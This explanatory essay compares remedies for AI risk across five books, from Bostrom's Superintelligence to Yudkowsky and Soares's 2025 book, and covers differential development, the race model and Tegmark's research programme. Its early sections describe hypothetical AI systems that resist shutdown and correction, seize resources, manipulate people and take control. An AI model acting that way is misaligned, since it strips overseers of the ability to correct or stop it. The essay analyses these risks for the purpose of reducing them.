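# How popular books on AI risk changed their remedies, from Superintelligence (2014) to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025)

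## What are the five books, and what are they trying to prevent?

Since 2014, five widely read books have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or leave human civilisation permanently crippled. They are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The six authors agree on most of the diagnosis but disagree about the remedy. Bostrom wanted safety research to get ahead of AI capability, whereas eleven years later Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

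Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every cognitive task. A superhuman chess engine does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. This definition leaves open whose intentions should count. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, allows for those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

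An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war or climate change could kill billions of people without causing either. Ord's estimates depend on this distinction, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) explains.

### The argument the books share

The argument predates all five books. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom and Tegmark both quote the passage, which gives a reason to doubt that progress would stop at the human level. Tegmark, a physicist, adds that a brain is an arrangement of quarks and electrons that computes, and that no law of physics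 forbids a better arrangement.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more capable system need not be kinder. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His best-known example is a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. With enough power, it would turn the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. Limiting the number of paperclips does not obviously help. Burden describes a machine ordered to make one million paperclips and then shut down. The machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, and each recount makes success slightly more likely, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

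People would presumably notice such a mistake and try to correct it. But whatever a system's goal, it will achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off, rewrites the goal or cuts off its resources. Systems with very different goals would therefore have the same reasons to prevent shutdown, keep their goals intact and acquire resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview about the book, Bostrom (2014) said that if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck, the other great apes would hardly stand a better chance against us, because we would foresee their attempts to use it and take precautions. A very capable system with the wrong goal would likewise resist correction, and it could take control.

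This does not require malice, consciousness or a robot body. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* says an internet connection may be enough, because a superintelligence could pay or manipulate people to act for it.

Long before he co-wrote the 2025 book, Soares showed with colleagues why it is hard to build a score-maximising system that lets people switch it off. If the designers assign too low a value to a press of the shutdown button, the system does best by preventing the press. If they assign too high a value, it does best by provoking people into pressing the button. Even if the values balance exactly, according to Burden, the system has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

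The explanation of how an AI would acquire a wrong goal changed between the first book and the last. Much of the discussion around 2014 concerned goals that programmers would specify badly. Yudkowsky and Soares start from training, in which nobody writes down the system's goals. They compare training to evolution, according to Scott Alexander's review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet it produced people who use contraception or join monasteries. Training that rewards an AI for obeying commands or keeping users chatting could likewise produce drives that match those aims only during training.

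One objection is that the paperclip and shutdown examples treat an AI as a maximiser of some quantity. Burden points out that humans do not choose that way, and it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. Other critics doubted that the problem was urgent. Tegmark quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who likened fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

The argument also depends on a series of claims, any of which could be false or take a century to come true. Alexander grants this, but thinks it is hard to assign the claims probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the full disaster within a decade, though he gives no calculation. Even if he is right, his estimate would justify concern but fall far short of showing that doom is certain. Alexander puts his own probability of doom below 25%.

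### Five books, eleven years

Bostrom, a philosopher, was directing the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He wrote partly for researchers. In a later interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said his aims included breaking a large, vague problem into smaller ones that academics could work on, and giving a more realistic picture of the future to anyone deciding where to direct scarce research effort. The book still reached the New York Times bestseller list, and the Future of Humanity Institute reported that it was among the top 25 nonfiction e-books there.

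Large language models did not exist in 2014. Bostrom called Google's search engine arguably the greatest AI system yet built, and described nearly all existing systems as narrow. The best programs for the board game Go played like very strong amateurs, and he thought they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. A program from the AI company DeepMind beat one of the world's top players in 2016.

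Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, published *Life 3.0* in August 2017. By then neural networks, programs that learn from examples, had driven several years of rapid progress, but each system still did one kind of task. Tegmark wrote for the general public because he thought AI researchers should not be the only people discussing everyone's future. The book opens with a short story in which a company's secret AI project ends up running the world. Tegmark invited readers to vote on the future they wanted, and his *Superintelligence survey* (2017) reports answers from 14,866 people. The hardcover of *Life 3.0* spent two weeks on the New York Times bestseller list.

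Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He published *Human Compatible*, his book for general readers, in 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model that could write passable paragraphs. In the book, he compares humanity to someone who receives an e-mail from a superior alien civilisation saying it will arrive in 30–50 years, and whose account sends back an out-of-office message. Time retells the passage in its profile of him.

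*The Precipice* followed in March 2020, a few months before GPT-3, a much larger model that could do many kinds of tasks from written instructions. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also wrote for general readers. He surveys existential risks of all kinds, from asteroids to nuclear war, and ranks AI as the largest.

Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Soares is its president. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on 16 September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT. By then, hundreds of millions of people were using language models and companies were openly competing to build superintelligence. The book was on the New York Times bestseller list of 5 October. Yudkowsky and Soares address the general public, and ask readers to talk to people they know, protest and vote.

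The five warnings are not independent, because the six authors had heard one another's arguments. All six appear in a photograph in *Life 3.0* from a conference on AI safety that Tegmark helped to organise in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Tegmark (2017) thanks both Ord and Soares for comments on his manuscript. Their agreement about the danger is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, but their disagreement about what to do is more interesting.

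### Probabilities and dates

Only Ord puts his own number on the chance of catastrophe. The table gives each author's estimate where there is one.

| Book | Year | Probability of catastrophe | Expected arrival of advanced AI | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | None given | No date of his own; surveyed experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and Bostrom leaned later | Safety work that outpaces capability, with collaboration |
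| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 2017 | None given | No date of his own; median answer of 2055 in a poll of AI researchers | A research programme for beneficial AI |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | None given | Within his children's lifetime | A new way of designing AI |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | About 1 in 10 from unaligned AI in the next 100 years | Roughly even odds within a century | Institutions that protect the long-term future |
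| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | No figure; near-certain if anyone builds superintelligence | None given | A treaty that halts development |

The dates are uncertain. The experts Bostrom cites estimated when a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and thought the experts had given too little weight to late dates. He also gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence following soon after human-level AI. Tegmark's figure comes from a poll at the Puerto Rico conference. The Future of Life Institute gives that poll's median as 2045, ten years earlier than the book does.

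Russell gave his estimate at a World Economic Forum meeting and stressed that it was off the record. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) recounts from the book that a newspaper article reported it within two hours. A writer for the NZ Herald took "my kid's lifetime" to mean the next 70 or 80 years, and added that Russell admits he is probably wrong.

Tegmark, at least, deliberately leaves out a probability. He compares safety research to home insurance, which is worth a modest premium if the chance of fire is non-negligible, whatever the exact figure. Ord does give numbers, including 1 in 6 for all existential risks together over the century and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, but he tells readers not to treat them as precise or completely objective. He gives them "to show the right order of magnitude", in a passage that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential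 risk estimates* reproduces.

Ord's 1 in 10 combines the chance that very capable AI arrives this century with the chance that it then goes wrong, while the title of the 2025 book is only about the second. Ord gives AI that outperforms humans at almost every task about a 1 in 2 chance of arriving this century, which implies a risk of about 1 in 5 if it does arrive (1/10 divided by 1/2). Yudkowsky and Soares put that conditional risk close to certainty. Alexander finds their institute cagey about its number and guesses 95–99% for AI wiping out humanity. Their estimate is therefore roughly five times Ord's, a gap that is narrower than the table suggests but still very wide.

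### How to compare remedies

A remedy is what an author thinks people should do about AI risk, whether they are researchers, company heads, officials or ordinary citizens. The five remedies differ so much in kind that ranking them from mild to severe would hide most of the important differences, but asking the same five questions about each makes them comparable.

1. Who must act? A single donor can fund safety research, while a treaty needs several governments to agree.
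2. What does the remedy restrict? It may restrict nothing and only add research or institutions. It may rule out certain designs, limit the largest training runs, or forbid research that makes AI more efficient.
3. How binding is it? Professional norms, company promises, national laws and treaties with inspectors differ in what happens to someone who ignores them.
4. When does it start? Some measures can begin at once. Others wait for a trigger, such as a system that reaches a certain capability.
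5. When does it end? There may be a date, a condition or no stated end.

A proposed restriction can be drastic without being long or binding. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but nobody was obliged to comply.

That letter called for a pause, meaning a temporary stop to some AI development with a set length or a stated condition for resuming. A halt is a binding stop to development toward superintelligence with no set end date, though it need not last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares expect their ban to last for decades, and Alexander describes them as wanting research to restart only in a distant future when the situation looks more promising. That condition is too vague to check, so their proposal counts as a halt. A pause could last longer than a halt, for example if the pause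 continued until researchers could prove a superintelligence safe and governments abandoned the halt after five years.

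## What did Bostrom recommend in 2014?

Most of *Superintelligence* concerns the danger and the technical methods that might contain it. In the last two chapters, Bostrom turns to what people should do. He wants researchers to make progress on the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence would do, before anyone builds one. He also wants the projects that might build one to collaborate instead of racing. He judges policies mainly from the impersonal view, on which lives that may or may not come to exist also count. He thinks that, on this view, humanity's main moral priority is to reduce existential risk.

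### Can anyone steer technology?

When a policymaker proposes to cut a research field's budget because of what the research might eventually lead to, researchers often answer that blocking it is futile, since someone will develop any technology that is feasible and powerful. Bostrom notes that they almost never say this when a policymaker proposes to increase the budget, even though the same reasoning implies that the extra money would achieve nothing because others would do the work anyway.

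Bias could explain the double standard, but so could national self-interest. Suppose a technology gives a small benefit to the country that develops it but does a larger harm to everyone. A government that thinks other countries will develop it expects to suffer the harm either way, so it might as well take the benefit. If every government reasons like this, countries will develop the technology even though the world would be better off without it.

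Bostrom accepts much of the objection's premise. Under his technological completion conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research and development effectively cease. In an endnote, he compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The sand piles up wherever people pour it, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring.

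Even so, the futility objection does not follow. Research might stop, most obviously because of a catastrophe. And if every technology does arrive eventually, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then. Governments and donors can influence all three by choosing which work to fund.

This is the reasoning behind differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper, which Nielsen (2024) quotes at length in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom's advice on biotechnology in that paper was to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Speeding up everything equally would only make the same events happen sooner, in the same order.

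The principle is difficult to apply. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, the science policy researcher Brundage (2015) calls the principle hard to disagree with but finds little guidance on which technologies to speed or slow, or how. Nielsen adds that well-informed people disagree about what counts as protective. For example, a missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Superintelligence itself is hard to classify. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies worth promoting and thought it should come early because it would reduce other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way.

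### What should come first, and how soon?

By 2014 Bostrom's view was more qualified, but he still thought superintelligence should come before some other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. A well-controlled superintelligence would help humanity manage nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help control a superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that each carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and that a superintelligence which goes well removes the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both dangers in turn, and the total is 19% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). Bostrom admits in an endnote that the opposite order could be better if an easier challenge forced countries to build institutions they would need for the harder one.

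This argument supports a particular order, but it does not show that superintelligence should come soon. Bostrom gives several reasons to think building it will become less risky over decades. Researchers had only recently recognised the control problem and had found most of the best ideas about it in the previous decade or so. With more time they would probably find better ones, and if the problem is very hard, useful progress might continue for a century or more. International cooperation and public understanding might also improve, though he leaves readers to decide how optimistic to be about that.

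How much danger waiting adds depends on the kind of risk. A state risk comes from remaining in a certain condition, and it grows with time. The longer humanity stays on one planet, or in a world of rival nuclear powers, the greater the chance of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war. A step risk comes from making a transition, and how long the transition takes may hardly matter, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

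Bostrom thought the creation of superintelligence may be a step risk, in which case preparation matters more than speed. He also judged the state risk in 2014 to be low, with an existential catastrophe very unlikely within a decade if technology stayed as it was. A ten-year delay would therefore add little risk and might improve safety a good deal.

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, reports Kenzi Amodei's objection to that judgement about state risk (Grace 2015, *Superintelligence 27*). Astronomers can detect around 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread through space, so at least one step between a young star and such a civilisation must be extraordinarily hard. If that step lies in humanity's future, something usually stops civilisations at about our stage. A runaway superintelligence is an unlikely candidate, because it would probably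 spread visibly through space itself. Other dangers, including unknown ones, would then deserve more weight than Bostrom gives them. But the hard step may equally well lie in the past, for example at the origin of life, and in that case the absence of visible civilisations is not evidence about the risks of the next decade.

Faster computer hardware looked undesirable to Bostrom for several reasons besides the loss of time.

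- Abundant computing power can substitute for skill. Developers could succeed by brute force, without understanding their system well enough to control it.
- When someone finally finds the right program, there may be far more computing power available than it needs. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang. It would make the takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, more abrupt, and people would have less time to respond.
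- Cheap computing power would help small projects catch up with large ones, which he thought more likely to solve the control problem.

A faster takeoff could also help by making a singleton more likely. "Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a world with a single decision-making authority at the top, which could prevent later wars and technology races. He still tentatively concluded that faster hardware was bad on balance. But he saw little prospect of influencing the pace of hardware and recommended putting the effort elsewhere, so he proposed no limit on compute.

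Bostrom's longest worked example of differential development is whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular human brain into software. An emulation might inherit human motives, so promoting it could seem safer than promoting AI. But the research could instead produce AI that uses some of the brain's methods without its motives, a link between technologies that Bostrom called a coupling. He thought such AI would probably be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch. Even if emulation succeeded, humanity would still have to get through the arrival of AI afterwards. He recommended this route only to people who were very pessimistic about solving the control problem for AI and not too worried about these complications.

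### The race model

A race dynamic is competition in which each developer cuts back on safety to avoid losing to a rival. It can arise even if the rival doesn't exist. Bostrom notes that the Allies built the atomic bomb faster because they wrongly believed Germany might be close to having one.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and *µ* equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

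The number *µ* measures how much capability matters. If *µ* is large, the most capable team usually wins and a team gains little by cutting corners. If it is close to zero, the most reckless team wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

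Suppose five teams have *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all five start at complete safety, each has a 1 in 5 chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/*µ*, or 0.005. Because a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0, this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the one case in five where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The gain is larger, so the team cuts its safety, and so do the others.

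As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At *s* = 0.4, the same small cut gains 0.005 × 0.4, or 0.002, which only equals the loss it causes. The teams stop cutting safety there, leaving a 60% chance of a disaster that none of them wants.

In general, teams without information choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams instead of five, the example gives *s* = 1 and no risk. With five teams and half the enmity, it gives *s* = 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster.

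The table shows what happens when teams learn more. It uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, again with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when taking more risk would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if that capability is low. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in the model. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and *µ* is small.

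Bostrom's claim in the book that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario is slightly too strong, and the paper describes an exception. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If *µ* is 10 and *e* is 1, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The exception has little practical importance because it appears only where capability matters a great deal and the risk is already low.

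Bostrom's short description of the model can also mislead. Grace (2015) points out in *Superintelligence 28* that Bostrom describes safety as if it had only drawbacks for a team, in which case no team would take precautions even without rivals. In the full model, the winner benefits from its own precautions, so competition leads to less safety than the teams would like, and to none at all only in the extreme case where capability hardly matters.

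Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real AI developers, so the percentages are not forecasts, but they show which changes would help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, reducing enmity through joint projects and shared aims, and favouring technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Teams that trust one another could also agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium.

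### Collaboration and the common good

Bostrom expects several benefits from collaboration. Projects would hurry less and spend more on safety. They would share ideas about the control problem, which they are less likely to do when relations are hostile. States would also have less reason to attack each other's projects. In a winner-takes-all race, a country that is falling behind might strike in desperation, and the leading country might strike first because it expects an attack.

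He also thinks a broad collaboration would share the gains more widely. He argues that fairness requires some sharing because a project that builds superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it. He thinks self-interest favors sharing too. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one unoccupied galaxy for every living person. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, so they should welcome a deal that guarantees everyone a share.

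The argument is less persuasive to some people. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive will not settle for an equal share. A utilitarian may value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one, because they could support a billion times as many happy lives. Bostrom adds that wealth might in future buy things it cannot buy today, such as a life a thousand times longer, which would make greed more reasonable than it is now.

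Collaboration could mean teams pooling their work, companies merging or investing in one another, or states running a joint project. The particle physics laboratory CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station are precedents, but those were fairly open and this project could not be. Bostrom describes an extremely tightly controlled project whose scientists might have to live in physical isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single monitored channel. He thought this level of security was almost unattainable in 2014, but possible later in the century with better surveillance and lie detection.

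Bostrom calls a collaboration broad if it has many sponsors, even if it has few staff. For example, all of humanity could sponsor the project through the United Nations General Assembly while one scientist did the work.

Early in AI's development, nobody knows who will win, so every party has a reason to accept an equal division. That reason weakens as a leader emerges. But governments are unlikely to negotiate a worldwide agreement about a technology that few of them yet take seriously. An early joint project might also speed up AI, which would defeat part of its purpose.

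Bostrom proposes starting with a moral norm he calls the common good principle, under which developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. People and organisations working on AI could adopt it voluntarily at first. Governments could later write it into law and treaties, once it had been turned into specific, verifiable requirements.

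He gives one example of a more specific commitment, the windfall clause. A company would promise that if its annual profits passed a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars, it would distribute the excess to all of humanity. Because almost no company expects to earn that much, the promise costs almost nothing to make and is little evidence that a company would keep it. The company would have to honour it only when it was richer and more powerful than any company before it, and Bostrom acknowledges that the guarantee's value depends on how far people can trust it. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 28* made a similar objection to the principle as a whole, arguing that everyone would support it beforehand but whoever gained the lead would stop sharing.

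Brundage thinks these proposals lack detail. For instance, Bostrom recommends that companies invest in their rivals but does not explain how anyone could bring this about in a competitive market. Brundage also observes that people had long called for technology to serve shared values, so it is unclear how much the principle adds. A later paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, sets out what good policy should take into account and leaves the concrete options to further work.

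### What to do now

In the last chapter, Bostrom asks what people could usefully do before anyone knows how superintelligence will arrive. He argues that the value of a discovery depends on how much it matters to have the information earlier than it would otherwise have been available. A mathematician who solves a famous problem ten years early may have achieved little if nobody needed the answer in those ten years, and a superintelligence could solve such problems later anyway. But a solution to the control problem is needed before superintelligence arrives.

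Bostrom looks for work that is urgent, that would help in a wide range of scenarios and that a little extra effort would noticeably advance. World peace fails the last test because many people already work on it and the obstacles are large. A commenter on Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015) questions the preference for work that helps in many scenarios, since the usual advice is to choose whatever has the best expected result. The commenter allows that the preference makes sense if people tend to overestimate the good their plans will do and underestimate the harm. Bostrom has a similar concern that well-meant efforts could make matters worse.

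Bostrom recommends strategic analysis and capacity building. Strategic analysis is mainly a search for crucial considerations, which are ideas that could reverse a plan, for example by showing that something everyone wanted to speed up is harmful. Capacity building means assembling donors, researchers and institutions that take the long-term future seriously and can redirect their efforts as they learn more. He would accept slower technical progress for a while to fill the field with people who care about safety.

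Bostrom's recommendations include the culture of AI projects. He wants teams that would abandon a system they had spent years and millions of dollars on, even as it was beginning to work, if they learned that a completely different design would be a bit safer. He expects most teams to find reasons to doubt the evidence.

He then suggests two more specific measures.

- **Technical safety work.** Researchers should work on the control problem, but carefully, because some results would also help people build more capable AI. Work that brings superintelligence closer could easily do more harm than good.
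- **Best practices.** AI researchers should learn about whatever progress there is on control, and should contain experiments in which a system improves itself. They should also commit themselves publicly to safety and to the common good principle, and promise to increase their precautions as superintelligence comes nearer.

Almost all of these recommendations could begin at once and without governments. Donors, researchers and developers would do most of the work. No category of AI research would be forbidden, and commitments would be voluntary until someone made them law. Bostrom does not claim that such commitments are enough. He says pious words will not make a dangerous technology safe, but hopes that people who repeat them may gradually come to believe them.

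### Why slow down but not stop?

Bostrom favours slower progress toward superintelligence, with qualifications. He writes that slowing its development could be preferable if the risk of building it falls over time, especially if superintelligence is much riskier than other new technologies. He calls the need for time to solve the control problem a very strong consideration against superintelligence arriving extremely early. He also thinks solving some technical problems in AI would do harm by speeding up capability more than control. But he never proposes a moratorium, a legal limit or a treaty against development.

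One reason is practical. Bostrom compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. A single child should put it down and find an adult, but humanity is many children, each with a separate trigger, and there are no adults. He thinks the chance that all of them will put the bomb down is almost negligible. In an endnote on the race model, he quotes a report that cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, agreed that the United States would not restrain AI research even if it might lead to catastrophe, for fear that rival powers would gain a decisive advantage.

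He also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a great loss, because a controlled superintelligence could protect humanity from many other existential risks and help it use the resources of space. If we knew that some future step was destined to end in existential catastrophe, he says, humanity ought to slow or even reverse technological and social change so that more generations could live first. But he calls that much confidence in doom overly pessimistic. He adds that there is more reason to hurry on the person-affecting view, which considers only people who will exist anyway.

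The practical argument is weaker than it looks. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. Nielsen thinks this dismisses partial bans too quickly. They can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Governments can also restrict a technology through its suppliers. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the United States has used this to restrict China's access to them.

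Bostrom's own reasoning supports Nielsen here. If a ten-year delay would be valuable, so would an imperfect ban that achieved one, even if someone eventually broke it. The main difficulty is that careful developers might obey the ban while reckless ones did not, which would give the lead to the people least likely to use it well. Bostrom does not work out whether the extra time would justify that.

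### Brundage's objections and the later race

In comments that Grace published in *Superintelligence 28*, Brundage agrees with much of the case for collaboration but questions two of its assumptions. The first is a fast takeoff. Bostrom models the growth of a machine's intelligence as the effort to improve it divided by its "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. If recalcitrance is low, a single project could quickly get far ahead of the world, and a secretive international laboratory would make sense. Brundage argues that such a laboratory makes much less sense if progress is slow and incremental. In his review, he cites the economist Robin Hanson, who sees intelligence as many separate skills and could find no plausible way for one project to improve them all much faster than everyone else combined.

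The race among companies has so far looked more like the incremental picture. Language models improved over several years and many releases, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the systems of 2025, while several companies sold rival products to the public. It would have been very hard to move that industry into one sealed laboratory. A fast takeoff is still possible, because Bostrom's concern is the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could be abrupt even if progress to human level was gradual. The objection also doesn't refute the race model, which assumes that the first team to succeed gains something very powerful, but not that the last stage is quick.

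Brundage also questions whether safety and capability trade off as they do in the model. Many AI researchers may care about safety for its own sake, and customers may prefer companies that behave well. If AI develops mainly as something that works closely with people, a safer system may be a better one. ChatGPT offers some support for this. Its developers trained it on human ratings of its answers, which made it more useful and less likely to produce offensive or dangerous text. Commercial pressure therefore favoured at least that kind of safety work.

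Other precautions take time. A company that spends an extra six months testing a finished system, or that abandons a promising design because it might be unsafe, gives its rivals six months or more to gain on it. The model applies to these precautions, which may matter most for a system that could resist correction. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 28* replied to Brundage that people should concentrate on the cases where incentives do not already favour safety. That is sensible advice, but it does not establish how common those cases are. If most important precautions also improve the product, competition is less dangerous than the model implies, and Bostrom's case for collaboration is weaker.

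## How was Tegmark's research programme meant to make AI beneficial?

Bostrom wanted researchers to solve the control problem before anyone built a superintelligence. But in 2014 very few people were working on it, and no funder had held an open competition for such work. Tegmark's remedy in *Life 3.0* is to make AI safety an ordinary, well-funded branch of AI research and to finish the work before advanced AI arrives. The epilogue describes how he had already begun through the Future of Life Institute, which he founded in 2014 with Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna and others.

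### The wisdom race

Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, describes a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. For most of history, wisdom could lag without much harm because people could learn from their mistakes, as when they invented the car first and seat belts and airbags later. Tegmark thinks that with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI, people have to work out the precautions in advance, because the first serious mistake might also be the last.

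Tegmark's programme tried to keep wisdom ahead of power only by speeding up wisdom, whereas Bostrom's differential technological development also includes slowing power down. In a July 2015 interview that Carrier Management (2015) published, Tegmark said that all previous investment had gone into making systems more intelligent and that his institute's grants were the first investment in the other side. A few million dollars could make a large difference to a field that had almost no funding, and spending it required no permission from a government or a company.

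The plan can work only if the technical problems are solvable, researchers can identify them before dangerous systems exist and solve them in time, and developers use the solutions. Tegmark calls his attitude "mindful optimism". According to Cosmic Log (2017), he thought AI would be beneficial only if it incorporated safety measures that nobody had yet developed.

Tegmark did not think technical work would be enough. In the 2016 essay, he blames the slow response to climate change on Nash equilibria that leave everyone worse off, like the one in the race model. He wants social scientists to help design stronger incentives for the people who develop and control technology. The programme could pay for research on such incentives but could not impose them.

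### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the first grants

The institute held its first AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark writes that the goal was to shift the conversation "from worrying to working". He wanted participants to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research projects that could start right away. The organisers barred journalists, and nobody could repeat participants' remarks without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind on the scientific organising committee, along with senior researchers from Google and Microsoft.

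The conference led to an open letter, which more than 8,000 people signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the text and lists prominent signatories, including Bostrom, Russell, Ord, Yudkowsky and Soares. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and a well-known sceptic about AI takeover, also signed, which is less surprising given the wording. The letter recommends more research on making AI systems do what people want, suggests that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and refers to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". It does not mention extinction or propose any limit on development.

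Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke at the conference and then gave the institute $10 million for research. He said the agreement among leading AI researchers had persuaded him. According to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, most of the money was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

In July 2015 the institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Kumar (2015) describes some of them in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Three teams would develop ways for AI systems to learn people's preferences by watching them. Others would study how AI systems could explain their decisions, how to keep weapons under human control, and how to keep a superintelligence's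 goals aligned with human values. The institute kept the programme's remaining $4 million for whichever areas came to look most promising.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000 of the $7 million because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It was pleased with the result but had several reservations, the largest being that the research might prove useless. It also noted that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. This was possibly because the institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants from leading institutions then withdrew strong proposals. The under-representation mattered because deep learning became the basis of the systems that now cause most concern.

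### Four areas of research

The letter came with a longer document on what to study. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) begins with economics and law. For example, if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits and no thanks for the lives saved. The technical part covers four areas, which *Life 3.0* also explains to general readers.

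Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, which answers the question "Did I build the system right?" Programmers had already verified seL4, the core of an operating system, with a mathematical proof that gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. But a proof about ordinary software relies on a fixed machine that the programmer fully understands. A robot acts in surroundings that its designer only partly knows, and its behaviour changes as it learns.

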